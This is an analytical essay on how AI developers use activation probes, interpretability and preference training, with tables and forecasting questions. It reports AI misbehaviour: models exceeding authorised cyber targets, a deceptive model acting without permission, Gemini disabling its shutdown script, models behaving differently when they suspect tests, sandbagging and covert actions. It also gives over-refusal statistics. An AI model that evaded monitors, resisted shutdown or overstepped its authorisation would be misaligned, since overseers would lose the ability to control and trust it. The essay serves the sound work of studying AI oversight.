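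Activation monitoring has become more attractive because models can skip their written reasoning. A model must still compute activations to write a tool call, so a probe has data to analyse even when the chain of thought is empty. In this respect, probes and text monitors are economic substitutes. OpenAI named activation monitoring among the alternatives it was investigating.

But probes don't automatically fill the gap. Every token has activations, but nobody can be sure that a given probe will detect a plan to deceive in them. OpenAI evidently isn't sure either, since it uses a text reviewer to look for what the probes missed in the 5% sample. If models become better at hiding things from the reviewer, OpenAI will also become worse at measuring how much its probes miss. Network logs are another alternative to the chain of thought. Layer 3 compares them with the agent's account, and they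 record what the agent did whether or not it wrote down why.

The chain of thought also remains useful. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cyber environments with its safeguards removed, the model often acknowledged in its reasoning which targets it had permission to attack, then went beyond them. Mowshowitz, however, expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon "where it matters", though he grants that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

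OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It defines this as how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and the definition doesn't mention activations. A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Lower monitorability could in principle count against a model at these reviews, but OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra despite it.

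### What the tools changed

OpenAI did hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Financial Express's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes acted without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting accurately on what it had done. These are judgements about the model's behaviour. Before building later models on the same system, OpenAI planned to investigate the causes and, as its main remedy, do more reinforcement learning.

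The table lists this case with the others. Its last column gives the known effect on a release, rather than what a tool could do to a single request or training run.

| Developer and system | Stage | Internals-based tool | Training | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Golden Gate Claude (May 2024) | Public demonstration | Steering with one feature | Human feedback, Constitutional AI | None |
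| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Audit before release | Steering to suppress suspicion of a test | Human feedback, Constitutional AI, character training | No known delay |
| Google, Gemini (January 2026) | Live monitoring for misuse | Probe on prompts | Fine-tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning | None known; can affect single requests |
| Anthropic, Claude classifiers (January 2026) | Monitoring for misuse, tested on live traffic | Probe on prompts and answers | Feedback based on a constitution | Could help to meet a condition for release |
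| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | Audit before release | Natural language autoencoders | Feedback based on a constitution | No known delay |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Audit before release | Features related to concealment | Feedback based on a constitution | Restricted because of its cyber capabilities |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and later models (from August 2026) | Monitoring of training, evaluations and use | Probes as a first screen, with exceptions | Reward models, honesty training | None known; alarms can lead to a pause |
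| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Internal tests | None known | More reinforcement learning planned | Held back because of its behaviour |

The training column changes little over this period. Developers now use more sources of feedback, but every developer in the table still shapes its models by rewarding some outputs over others. The tools in the third column have gone from a demonstration to required parts of a monitoring system, but none has replaced a training method. The closest thing to steering in the later rows is a temporary intervention during an audit.

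This record has large gaps because developers choose what to disclose. An audit that found nothing interesting may get one line in a system card, or none. Developers also have good reasons not to describe probes that work, since attackers could use the details to get around them, so the use of internals may be wider than the table suggests. The table may also overstate use, because companies have more reason to announce a new safeguard than to announce that they have switched one off. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that parts of its traffic skip the probes, but it gave no detection rates. Its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, could publish only what OpenAI didn't consider confidential, and METR had to amend its first notice, which had said that all the weaknesses were fixed.

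Even full disclosure that a company uses a tool wouldn't show that the company relies on it. A better test of reliance is what would happen if the company switched the tool off. Without their misuse probes, Anthropic and Google would have to use far more computing power on text classifiers or accept that more attacks would succeed. Without Layer 0, OpenAI's reviewer would have to read much more of the traffic that now passes through it, but nothing would change for frontier training runs or internal Codex traffic. If Anthropic had skipped the interpretability part of its audits, it would have understood Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 less well but probably released them at about the same time.

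In February 2026, Nanda judged the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards to be experimental and "non-load-bearing". That still seems right about release decisions. No developer is known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of something that only its internals revealed. The Mythos Preview audit came closest, since the features helped to settle what the written reasoning left unclear, but that finding concerned early versions of the model and wasn't the reason for the restriction. Nanda's description fits the live monitors less well. He had already made an exception for misuse probes, and OpenAI has since made activation probes the first stage of monitoring for much of its work. OpenAI relies on them to some extent there, but it has ensured that no frontier training run depends on them.

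His judgement may not hold for much longer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing as its three approaches. The monitoring includes probes, and an outside team may soon add more. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and analyse the internals of its models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research, another of the four, will examine whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its developers.

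Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in finding that model internals matter. OpenAI says the assessments will complement its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed. If OpenAI ever rejects a safety case because of what Goodfire finds in a model's activations, it will have used evidence from the model's internals to decide whether a frontier model moves forward.

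## Evidence on competition for money, staff and computing

Goodfire's researchers will take up OpenAI engineers' time that could have gone to post-training. The complementarity objection does not account for this kind of competition. Preference optimisation and interpretability also draw on the same staff, money and computing at a developer, and its customers will tolerate only so many wrongly refused requests from the two combined.

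Total spending can hide this competition. Suppose a safety budget doubles from \$10 million to \$20 million, and the interpretability funding within it doubles from \$2 million to \$4 million. Interpretability and the rest of the budget both grow, but the extra \$2 million could have bought better preference data. The best evidence comes from cases where people had to choose between interpretability and preference optimisation.

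### Staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Non-technical safety staff grew from 100 to 500 over the same period, so the technical share of the field fell from 75% to about 55%.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies lightweight tools such as probes and steering to particular safety problems. That is 5 to 10% of the 600, if the two surveys used the same boundaries. More people work on interpretability as a whole. Wiblin wrote in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, though this is a looser count that may include students and part-timers.

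These figures are little use for measuring preference training, because many of the people who do it at large developers probably work in product teams, which a survey of safety researchers could easily leave out. A proper comparison would need the sizes of the interpretability and post-training teams at one company. Even that might mislead, because someone who went into interpretability out of fascination with neural networks might never have taken a job in post-training.

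A decision at Google DeepMind is more informative. Late in 2025, Nanda's team announced it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they now pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first and measure progress on a concrete task.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt that it learned little in the first half of the year, because it was measuring how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations. When it switched to practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but probes and steering vectors did better for concepts the researchers could already name. The team cut back its work on autoencoders, which no longer seemed useful enough "to justify the field’s levels of investment".

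They were also influenced by Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's suspicion that it was being tested raised its measured rate of misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%. Nanda points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the auditors could suppress this suspicion using the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, and that years of ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed almost nothing to the method.

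In another case the team investigated a model's behaviour without using its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Complex internals-based methods were expensive to apply to such a large model, so the team began with its chain of thought. The behaviour seemed to come from confusion over two conflicting instructions. When the team told Gemini that shutting down took priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation.

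Researchers' time was clearly scarce here, and sparse autoencoders, simpler internals-based tools and reading the model's text competed for it. János Kramár and Josh Engels, who co-wrote the post, are also the first two names on the January 2026 paper about Gemini's probes. But nothing in the team's account suggests that anybody moved to or from preference training. Nanda and colleagues do ask more researchers to follow them "on the margin", which would divide a limited workforce differently.

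In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues against abandoning the larger goal of full understanding, giving this as his own opinion and not that of OpenAI's interpretability team. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future systems to look very different from current ones, and thinks a method is more likely to keep working on them if researchers know why it works now.

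As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's recent work with a circuit from 2022 that involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the progress, as he partly concedes, because his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. He also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers have devised.

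One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, but still wanted work like Gao's to continue as part of a portfolio. Another was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing different approaches. Pursuing different approaches seems sensible for the field as a whole, but it doesn't determine how many people either company should assign.

### Money

Goodfire raised \$150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of \$1.25 billion. The round is discussed in *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with two of the company's leaders. The sum is large for interpretability, but it's a poor guide to what developers spend on safety. Some of Goodfire's work is in other fields, such as studying how a model predicts Alzheimer's diagnoses. Its investors also weren't choosing between Goodfire and a developer's budget for preference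 data, so most of this money was probably new to the field.

Competition becomes more likely when a developer pays for interpretability out of its own budget. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda doubted that a developer would pay Goodfire much more than it would cost to rediscover the company's methods. He put the limit at about \$25 million, though he thought it was probably much lower, and counted around five potential customers. If all five paid the maximum, Goodfire would receive \$125 million, less than it raised in this round.

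A critic in the same discussion saw no way for Goodfire to make enough profit to justify its valuation except by helping to train frontier models. Nanda thought companies adapting open models would make better customers. According to the podcast's host, Goodfire's leaders accept that their training techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. So the valuation isn't evidence that developers are about to move money from preference training to interpretability.

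Post-training costs include wages, computing and payments to contractors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one shared expense, payments to outside workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but gives no amounts. Time these workers spend comparing answers is not available for attacking the model. Time spent on attacks may help with both jobs, however, since successful attacks can become training data.

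Nobody can say how closely preference optimisation and interpretability compete for money without one developer's accounts for both. People who design safeguards seem to assume that money is tight. A comment on the DeepMind post quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who spends most of his time on measures that companies could adopt on a low budget and also looks for ways to get them to raise that budget a little. If a probe's success leads a company to spend more on safety in general, preference training could benefit too.

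### Engineering and computing

Nanda called adding model internals to highly optimised training systems a "massive pain". A commenter asked why, suggesting that the developer could run the model, apply a probe to its activations and add the score to the reward.

Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". A developer could apply the probe while the model writes, or afterwards by feeding the finished text back through the model. The second way is easier to build, but the extra pass takes computing time. Refitting the probe regularly would be harder, because it puts an unusual operation in the middle of a training run. The participant who had estimated a few days of work disagreed about this too. He thought a probe uses so little memory and computing that it should hardly disturb the rest of the system, and that refitting it wouldn't be so bad either.

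The two may have had different costs in mind. The estimate of a few days covers labour, while Nanda was also worried about breaking a delicate system in the middle of an expensive run. If a run costs \$50 million and the change has a 1% chance of ruining it, the expected loss is \$500,000, far more than a few days of an engineer's time. At a 0.01% chance, the expected loss is \$5,000, and labour may well cost more. The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely the change is to break something, and neither side offered data on that.

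Nanda agreed that adding probes to the systems that serve live requests is feasible, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all done it. That work should also make it cheaper to train with probes, because a developer that can already read activations on live traffic could run training samples through much of the same software. In this respect, using probes on live traffic and using them in training share an expense more than they compete for money.

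The text monitor, rather than the probe, competes with preference training for computing, because probes take so little computing to run. The text monitor probably accounts for most of the computing that OpenAI's monitoring uses. A probe that reduces how much text this monitor has to process frees computing that the developer could use for training.

### Wrongly refused requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to make it refuse some harmless ones. A classifier outside the model also blocks some harmless requests, and customers don't care which of the two caused a refusal. Suppose customers will tolerate wrong refusals of 0.5% of harmless requests. If training causes 0.3%, the classifier can add only about 0.2%. If the developer retrains the model to wrongly refuse only 0.1%, the classifier can add about 0.4%, so the developer could lower its alarm threshold and catch more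 attacks.

Anthropic has moved much of the work of making these refusals out of the weights. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and the system card confirms that their weights are identical. Fable 5.1 is generally available, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Their predecessors also shared one model when they launched in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

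Any difference between the two products must therefore come from outside the weights. With the cyber safeguards off, the model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in an old version of Firefox. In Fable 5.1, the safeguards triggered across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability and passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

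The cyber safeguard follows the two-stage design of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, with a probe that screens all traffic and a language model that examines whatever the probe flags. The biology safeguard may work differently. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers trained according to written rules but doesn't say whether they read activations.

The system card also reports tests of the shared model without these probes and classifiers, on its own and with the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that Anthropic uses on its claude.ai website. "Safe responses" are the share of harmful requests where the response didn't help with the harm. "Wrong refusals" are the share of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects that the model refused.

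| Model | Safe responses, model alone | Safe responses, with system prompt | Wrong refusals, model alone | Wrong refusals, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The system prompt makes every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, it cuts unsafe responses from 533 to 47 per 10,000 harmful requests and adds 34 wrong refusals per 10,000 acceptable ones. So written instructions also use up some of customers' patience with wrong refusals, although they are neither preference training nor a tool based on the model's internals.

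On its own, the Fable 5.1 model refused none of the acceptable requests in this test, and its rate of safe responses fell below Opus 5's. These results are weak evidence that Anthropic relaxed its refusal training because the classifiers could take over. Most of the gap in safe responses comes from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the gap to biology or cybersecurity, the subjects that the extra safeguards cover.

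The external safeguards have caused a lot of frustration. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, accepting many wrong refusals because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic also gave the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and these safeguards are still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5. As models become more capable, safeguards may have to become more accurate just to keep wrong refusals from rising.

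Sending a wrongly blocked request to a weaker model harms the customer less than refusing it, since the customer still gets an answer, but some customers still objected. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His company may benefit when customers use several models, so his account is weak evidence of how widespread the complaint was. But Anthropic listed safeguards among the customer complaints that Fable 5.1 was meant to address.

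Anthropic reports large improvements but measures them inconsistently. It says in one place that the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, and in another that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, will see about 60% fewer interventions per session, a measure that would also include correct interventions. Part of the fall comes from a change of policy, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. For biology, Anthropic reports an 85% fall in interventions. The two announcements don't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell from these percentages how many harmless requests the safeguards still divert.

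The best evidence that training and external safeguards compete is Anthropic's decision to sell the same weights to two groups of customers. If Anthropic had trained the model to refuse all risky cybersecurity work, vetted defenders using Mythos 5.1 would get the same refusals as everyone else, and Anthropic would need a second model or some way to undo the training for them. A classifier can apply different rules to each group. External safeguards are therefore replacing refusal training in areas where the same request may come from an attacker or a defender, even if Anthropic never describes the choice that way.

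Anthropic still relies on training to make its models refuse plainly malicious requests. Mythos 5.1 refused harmful programming tasks about as often as Anthropic's other recent models, and those refusals did not come from a classifier. Anthropic has not replaced refusal training with internals-based tools alone, since even its cyber safeguard needs a language model to help decide what to block.

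## Forecasts and forecasting questions already on record

Few forecasting questions concern how developers will divide staff, money or computing between preference training and interpretability. Most are about how many papers researchers will publish, how well people will understand a model, or whether a tool will reach a stated accuracy. The question writers mostly avoided treating the two kinds of method as rivals. But nobody could settle some of the questions, and a forecaster would learn little from the answers to others.

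### Counting papers and measuring understanding

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' predictions. One Metaculus question is how many papers about AI safety, interpretability or explainability researchers will post to arXiv, an online archive, from 2021 through 2026. On 20 October 2024, the median forecast from 75 forecasters was about 6,970 papers, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 4,660 to 10,200. A second Metaculus question covers February 2021 to February 2031. On the same day, its median forecast from 49 forecasters was about 14,400, and the middle half ran from 8,400 to 23,400.

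The medians average about 1,160 papers a year for the first period and 1,440 for the second, so forecasters apparently expected output to grow. This is very weak evidence of what developers deploy. The total counts safety and interpretability papers together, so a surge of papers on safer preference training could raise it as much as a surge of papers on probes. Google's account of the probes it runs on Gemini would count as one paper, the same as a study of a toy model that nobody uses.

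Other questions are about understanding. *For typical SOTA AI systems in 2028*, a poll on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, is about whether users will be able to know a system's "true reasons" for a choice. The poll defines true reasons as a correct explanation, in terms people can understand, of how the system reached its decision. Respondents pick one of five bands, from below 10% to above 90%. The poll never closes, so nobody will score the answers.

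That definition leaves the method open, so a developer could train a model to explain itself honestly or read the explanation from its activations. But one commenter objected that a trained explanation is worth little if nobody can verify it, because users still wouldn't understand the model even if it understood itself. On this view, tools that read a model's internals make honesty training more valuable, which would make the two economic complements.

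Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, set a different test in Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. The pattern must mean something that would have been unfamiliar to researchers in AI and cognitive science in 2006. He gives the example of a study that would not qualify, which located a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in France and changed it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. Early AI programs could already represent a fact like that. A perfect detector of deception might not count either, since people understood deception well before 2006, so the market could resolve "no" despite great progress in safety. On 9 May 2026, the market had 789 traders and gave a 26% chance of "yes".

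A third market, Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, has a title that doesn't match its resolution criteria. It stood at 33% on 19 April 2026, with eight traders. The market resolves "yes" only when researchers agree that they have solved GPT-2 completely, and otherwise stays open indefinitely, but the title makes the 33% look like the share of the model that researchers understand. One trader pointed out the mismatch and suggested annulling the market.

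### A list written for a funder

*AI safety forecasting questions* is a long 2023 list compiled by Arb Research, a consultancy, with the forecaster Nuño Sempere and others. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, commissioned it. Its main interpretability question is whether, by 2025, 2030 or 2050, anyone will have used interpretability alone to predict that a large AI will misbehave. The model must have cost more than \$10 million to train. A "resolution council" of trusted judges would decide what counts as interpretability, but running the model to see what it does is excluded.

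Because of the word "only", the question compares internal with behavioural evidence and doesn't involve preference training. The wording is also inconsistent, since one successful prediction could satisfy the headline, while the details require a method that predicts misbehaviour systematically.

Another forecasting question is whether any single training run will use at least 4 million hours of human feedback, an input to preference training. Four million hours is roughly what 3,800 people would work full-time in six months. But a developer that switched from human judges to Constitutional AI would need fewer hours of human feedback without relying any less on preference optimisation.

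Another question on the list is what proportion of leading developers will try to monitor all their models above a certain size for deceptive alignment. It sensibly counts any kind of monitor, but its authors marked it as hard or impossible to resolve because developers may not publish their precautions.

The questions on the list that come closest to economic theory ask forecasters how much another \$10 million would raise the chance that each of several research approaches passes a particular test. For interpretability, the test is predicting misbehaviour, and for debate, in which models argue before a human judge, it is a perfect score on a set of questions about truthfulness. Because the tests differ, a funder can't compare the answers across approaches. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without the money.

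A template later in the list works better. Forecasters estimate the chance that a named judge will, in hindsight, consider a research agenda worth a \$10 million investment in 2023. A funder could use the same judge and sum to compare interpretability with preference training, and both could be judged worthwhile.

Metaculus later turned some of the list into public questions. Its announcement, *Metaculus Launches Future of AI Series Based on Research*, highlights frontier models, developers' safety teams and the EU AI Act, but doesn't mention interpretability.

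### Amodei's aim for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most AI model problems by 2027, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites Amodei as saying that reliably understanding a model's internals could take five to ten years, which would be between 2030 and 2035. The goal and the estimate needn't conflict, because a method could detect problems in a model without anyone reliably understanding its internals.

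Amodei set the 2027 aim as a target and gave no probability of reaching it. There is also no test for whether it has been met. To know whether a tool detects most problems, an auditor would have to know how many there are. Suppose auditors know of 40 problems in a model and a tool finds 30 of them, so its detection rate appears to be 75%. If the model has another 60 problems that neither the auditors nor the tool has found, the true rate is 30%.

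By late 2026, the evidence fell well short of the aim. Developers had good probes for a few known kinds of misuse, but "most problems" must include dishonesty and hidden goals. The best result on Anthropic's own honesty benchmark was an AUROC of 0.88, according to the background notes to *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027?*, from an unsigned collection of forecasting questions dated February 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical work such as lie detection, though its author finds the field exciting again.

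By the time Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda's expectations for interpretability had changed from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". If "by 2027" means the end of that year, Anthropic still has time to meet its interpretability goal, but it will probably succeed only if it adopts a narrow list of problems. Success wouldn't be evidence against preference training, because Amodei wanted interpretability to test training, not replace it.

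### Newer questions with stricter criteria

The February 2026 collection has much more precise criteria than the older questions. One question is whether a Western frontier developer will publish, by 1 July 2027, an interpretability method that detects scheming with an AUROC of at least 0.95 (or 95% accuracy on balanced data). The developer must demonstrate the method on a flagship model, in scenarios unlike those used to train the detector. The scheming must also have emerged from training, not from an instruction to deceive.

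Because of this last condition, a "no" in July 2027 could mean either that the detectors were poor or that the models behaved well. Researchers can't measure detection without examples, and the UK's AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that it had found no unprompted sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in more than 2,700 transcripts. Better training makes examples rarer. According to the same collection, OpenAI's deliberative alignment cut covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, which would leave 40 examples in 10,000 tests instead of 1,300.

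A second question is whether, before 2031, any of these developers will make verification of a model's internal goal-directed mechanisms a condition for releasing a superintelligent system. Research and secondary uses of interpretability don't count. In February 2026, no major developer's safety framework had such a condition. The question doesn't treat interpretability and preference optimisation as rivals, because a developer could adopt the condition and still train on preferences as before. Its weakness is that a developer could adopt the condition years before it has a superintelligent system, so a "yes" might reflect only a written policy.

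| Question | How it resolves | Rivalry between the two families |
|---|---|---|
| Papers to 2026 and 2031 | Count of papers | Ignores it |
| "True reasons" in 2028 | Never | Avoids it by accepting any method |
| Unfamiliar pattern by end of 2026 | Judgement of what was familiar in 2006 | Ignores it |
| GPT-2 "solved" | Consensus among researchers | Ignores it |
| Misbehaviour predicted from internals | Resolution council | Ignores it, but compares internals with behaviour |
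| 4 million hours of feedback | Resolution council | Ignores it |
| Monitoring for deceptive alignment | Council's estimate, if at all | Avoids it by accepting any monitor |
| Amodei's 2027 aim | No stated test | Avoids it by giving each family its own job |
| Scheming detected at 0.95 | Developer's publication | Ignores it |
| Verification before release | Developer's policy | Avoids it because both can be in use |

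### How much an answer would teach

A question can be uninformative even if it makes no false assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how informative questions are in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) for about an hour each. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate.

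A separate team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. This step matters especially for interpretability. The study's glossary uses "major progress in interpretability by 2030" as its example of a prompt that can't be resolved without a definition of "major".

To compute a question's value of information, the researchers needed three estimates from a forecaster: the chance of the final outcome $U$, the chance of the earlier event $c$, and the chance of $U$ if $c$ happens. The chance of $U$ if $c$ doesn't happen follows from these. The value is the expected change in belief,

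$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence, the measure behind the penalty in RLHF. Dividing by the largest possible value gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about $U$ that the answer should remove.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a released model will cause a disaster by 2035, and considers three hypothetical events:

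| Event | Chance of event | Disaster if it happens | Disaster if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors find hidden goals in a released model | 50% | 15% | 5% | 4.5% |
| A model sabotages its own developer | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| Every large developer still trains on preferences in 2028 | 99% | 9.9% | 20% | 0.1% |

The sabotage would be by far the most alarming news, but it is so unlikely that the first question is worth more. The numbers for the third question show why a forecast that preference training will continue has so little value.

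Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions that resolve by 2030 or later, and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The best popular question, about success in aligning superintelligence, removed 0.28% of the uncertainty, compared with 6.34% for the best interview question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response.

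The comparison somewhat favoured the interviews, because the same eight people had helped select most of those questions for their high value. They were also sceptics, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and they were estimating how much they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues found tentative signs that experts learned more from questions about alignment, while superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms. An interpretability question could therefore be valuable to one group but nearly useless to the other.

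### How often questions fail to resolve

Even a carefully written question may have to be annulled. *Mantic Monday*, an Astral Codex Ten column, describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. The market would also have resolved yes if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which in principle might have included an interruption of only half an hour.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how often such failures occur when language models write the questions. Their system drew on 2,500 news articles and company forecasts to write 14,073 questions. Other models rejected or merged all but 1,499, which all resolved by the end of 2025. An expert forecaster checked 100 of these at random and judged that three needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had stopped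 the data and two because the named sources didn't publish the required figures.

From this sample, the researchers estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, about half the historical rate of roughly 8% for questions written by people on Metaculus. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the difference isn't firmly established. The new questions also ran for three months at most, which gave their sources less time to disappear. Outside forecasters who rated a separate sample rejected 8.1% of the questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

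The researchers work at FutureSearch, which built the system. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* is more sceptical and predicts that superforecasters would demand clarification of questions written by language models. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest, since it sells the work of human forecasters.

In the study, questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no", which is a reason to discount developers' interpretability targets. Questions were also hard to resolve when someone had to establish that an obscure event had not happened. A developer could delay a model because of a probe's findings and never announce it, so a question about such a delay might resolve "no" only because the developer had kept quiet.

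Published commitments are easier to check, but many are vague. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* reports that it was difficult to write a question about whether developers would break their safety promises. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, described measures that the company "may" apply, so the company could hardly break its promise by not applying them.

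## Forecasting questions that allow for both methods

The six questions below are about what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will do, and each can still be answered if a company uses both families of methods. All three companies already use activation probes to monitor at least some traffic. Forecasters answer each question separately for each company. The probabilities in this section are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

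### Terms, dates and sources

The phrase "uses interpretability" is too vague to resolve a forecasting question, because a company could apply it to a probe that blocks requests or to one chart in a system card. In these questions, a tool is internals-based only if it reads or alters the activations or weights of the model under examination, or of a copy of that model. A text monitor doesn't count, even though it has activations of its own, because it judges another model by that model's text.

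A company's flagship is the most capable model it sells to outside customers on the date in question.

| Question | Period | Main sources | If the company says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-preference training and an internals-based release gate: both, one or neither? | Flagship on 31 December 2028 | System card, safety framework | No gate. For training, the company's last statement holds for two years, then the question is void |
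| 2. Did a finding from a model's internals delay or change a release? | 2027 and 2028 | Company statements, audit reports, signed accounts by staff | "No" |
| 3. Did a score derived from internals help to train the flagship? | Flagship on 31 December 2028 | System card, research papers | "Undisclosed", a third answer |
| 4. How many more failures does a probe catch when added to a text monitor? | Tests published in 2027 and 2028 | Research papers, outside evaluators | Void |
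| 5. What share of monitored traffic do probes screen? | December 2028 | System card, monitoring reports | "Undisclosed" |
| 6. Will probe use widen if chain-of-thought monitorability falls, and if it doesn't? | Condition in 2027, outcome in 2028 | System cards, monitoring reports | Void if the condition is unknown, otherwise "no" |

Evidence about these periods counts if it appears by 30 June 2029. Three judges, whom the organiser names in advance, decide unclear cases.

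### Preference training and a release gate

> Will the company's flagship model on 31 December 2028 have been trained on human preferences, been required to pass a check of its internals before release, both, or neither?

"Human preferences" here means comparisons or ratings that people made and that the company used to train the flagship or its reward model. This definition is narrower than preference optimisation as a whole because a joint forecast for a gate and a nearly certain practice would reveal little about whether the two go together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.99 chance that the flagship's training includes some kind of preference optimisation, and a 0.10 chance that a gate exists. The chance of both must then lie between 0.09 and 0.10, and it would be 0.099 if the two were independent.

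Under the narrower wording, the answer changes to "no" if a company replaces its human judges with models that apply written principles, even though preference optimisation is as important as before.

A release gate is a written condition, made public before a model's release, that the company can release it only if a particular test of the model's internals gives a stated result. A promise to consider interpretability findings is too weak to count. A required level of protection is also too weak if a text classifier alone could provide it, even if the company uses a probe to do so.

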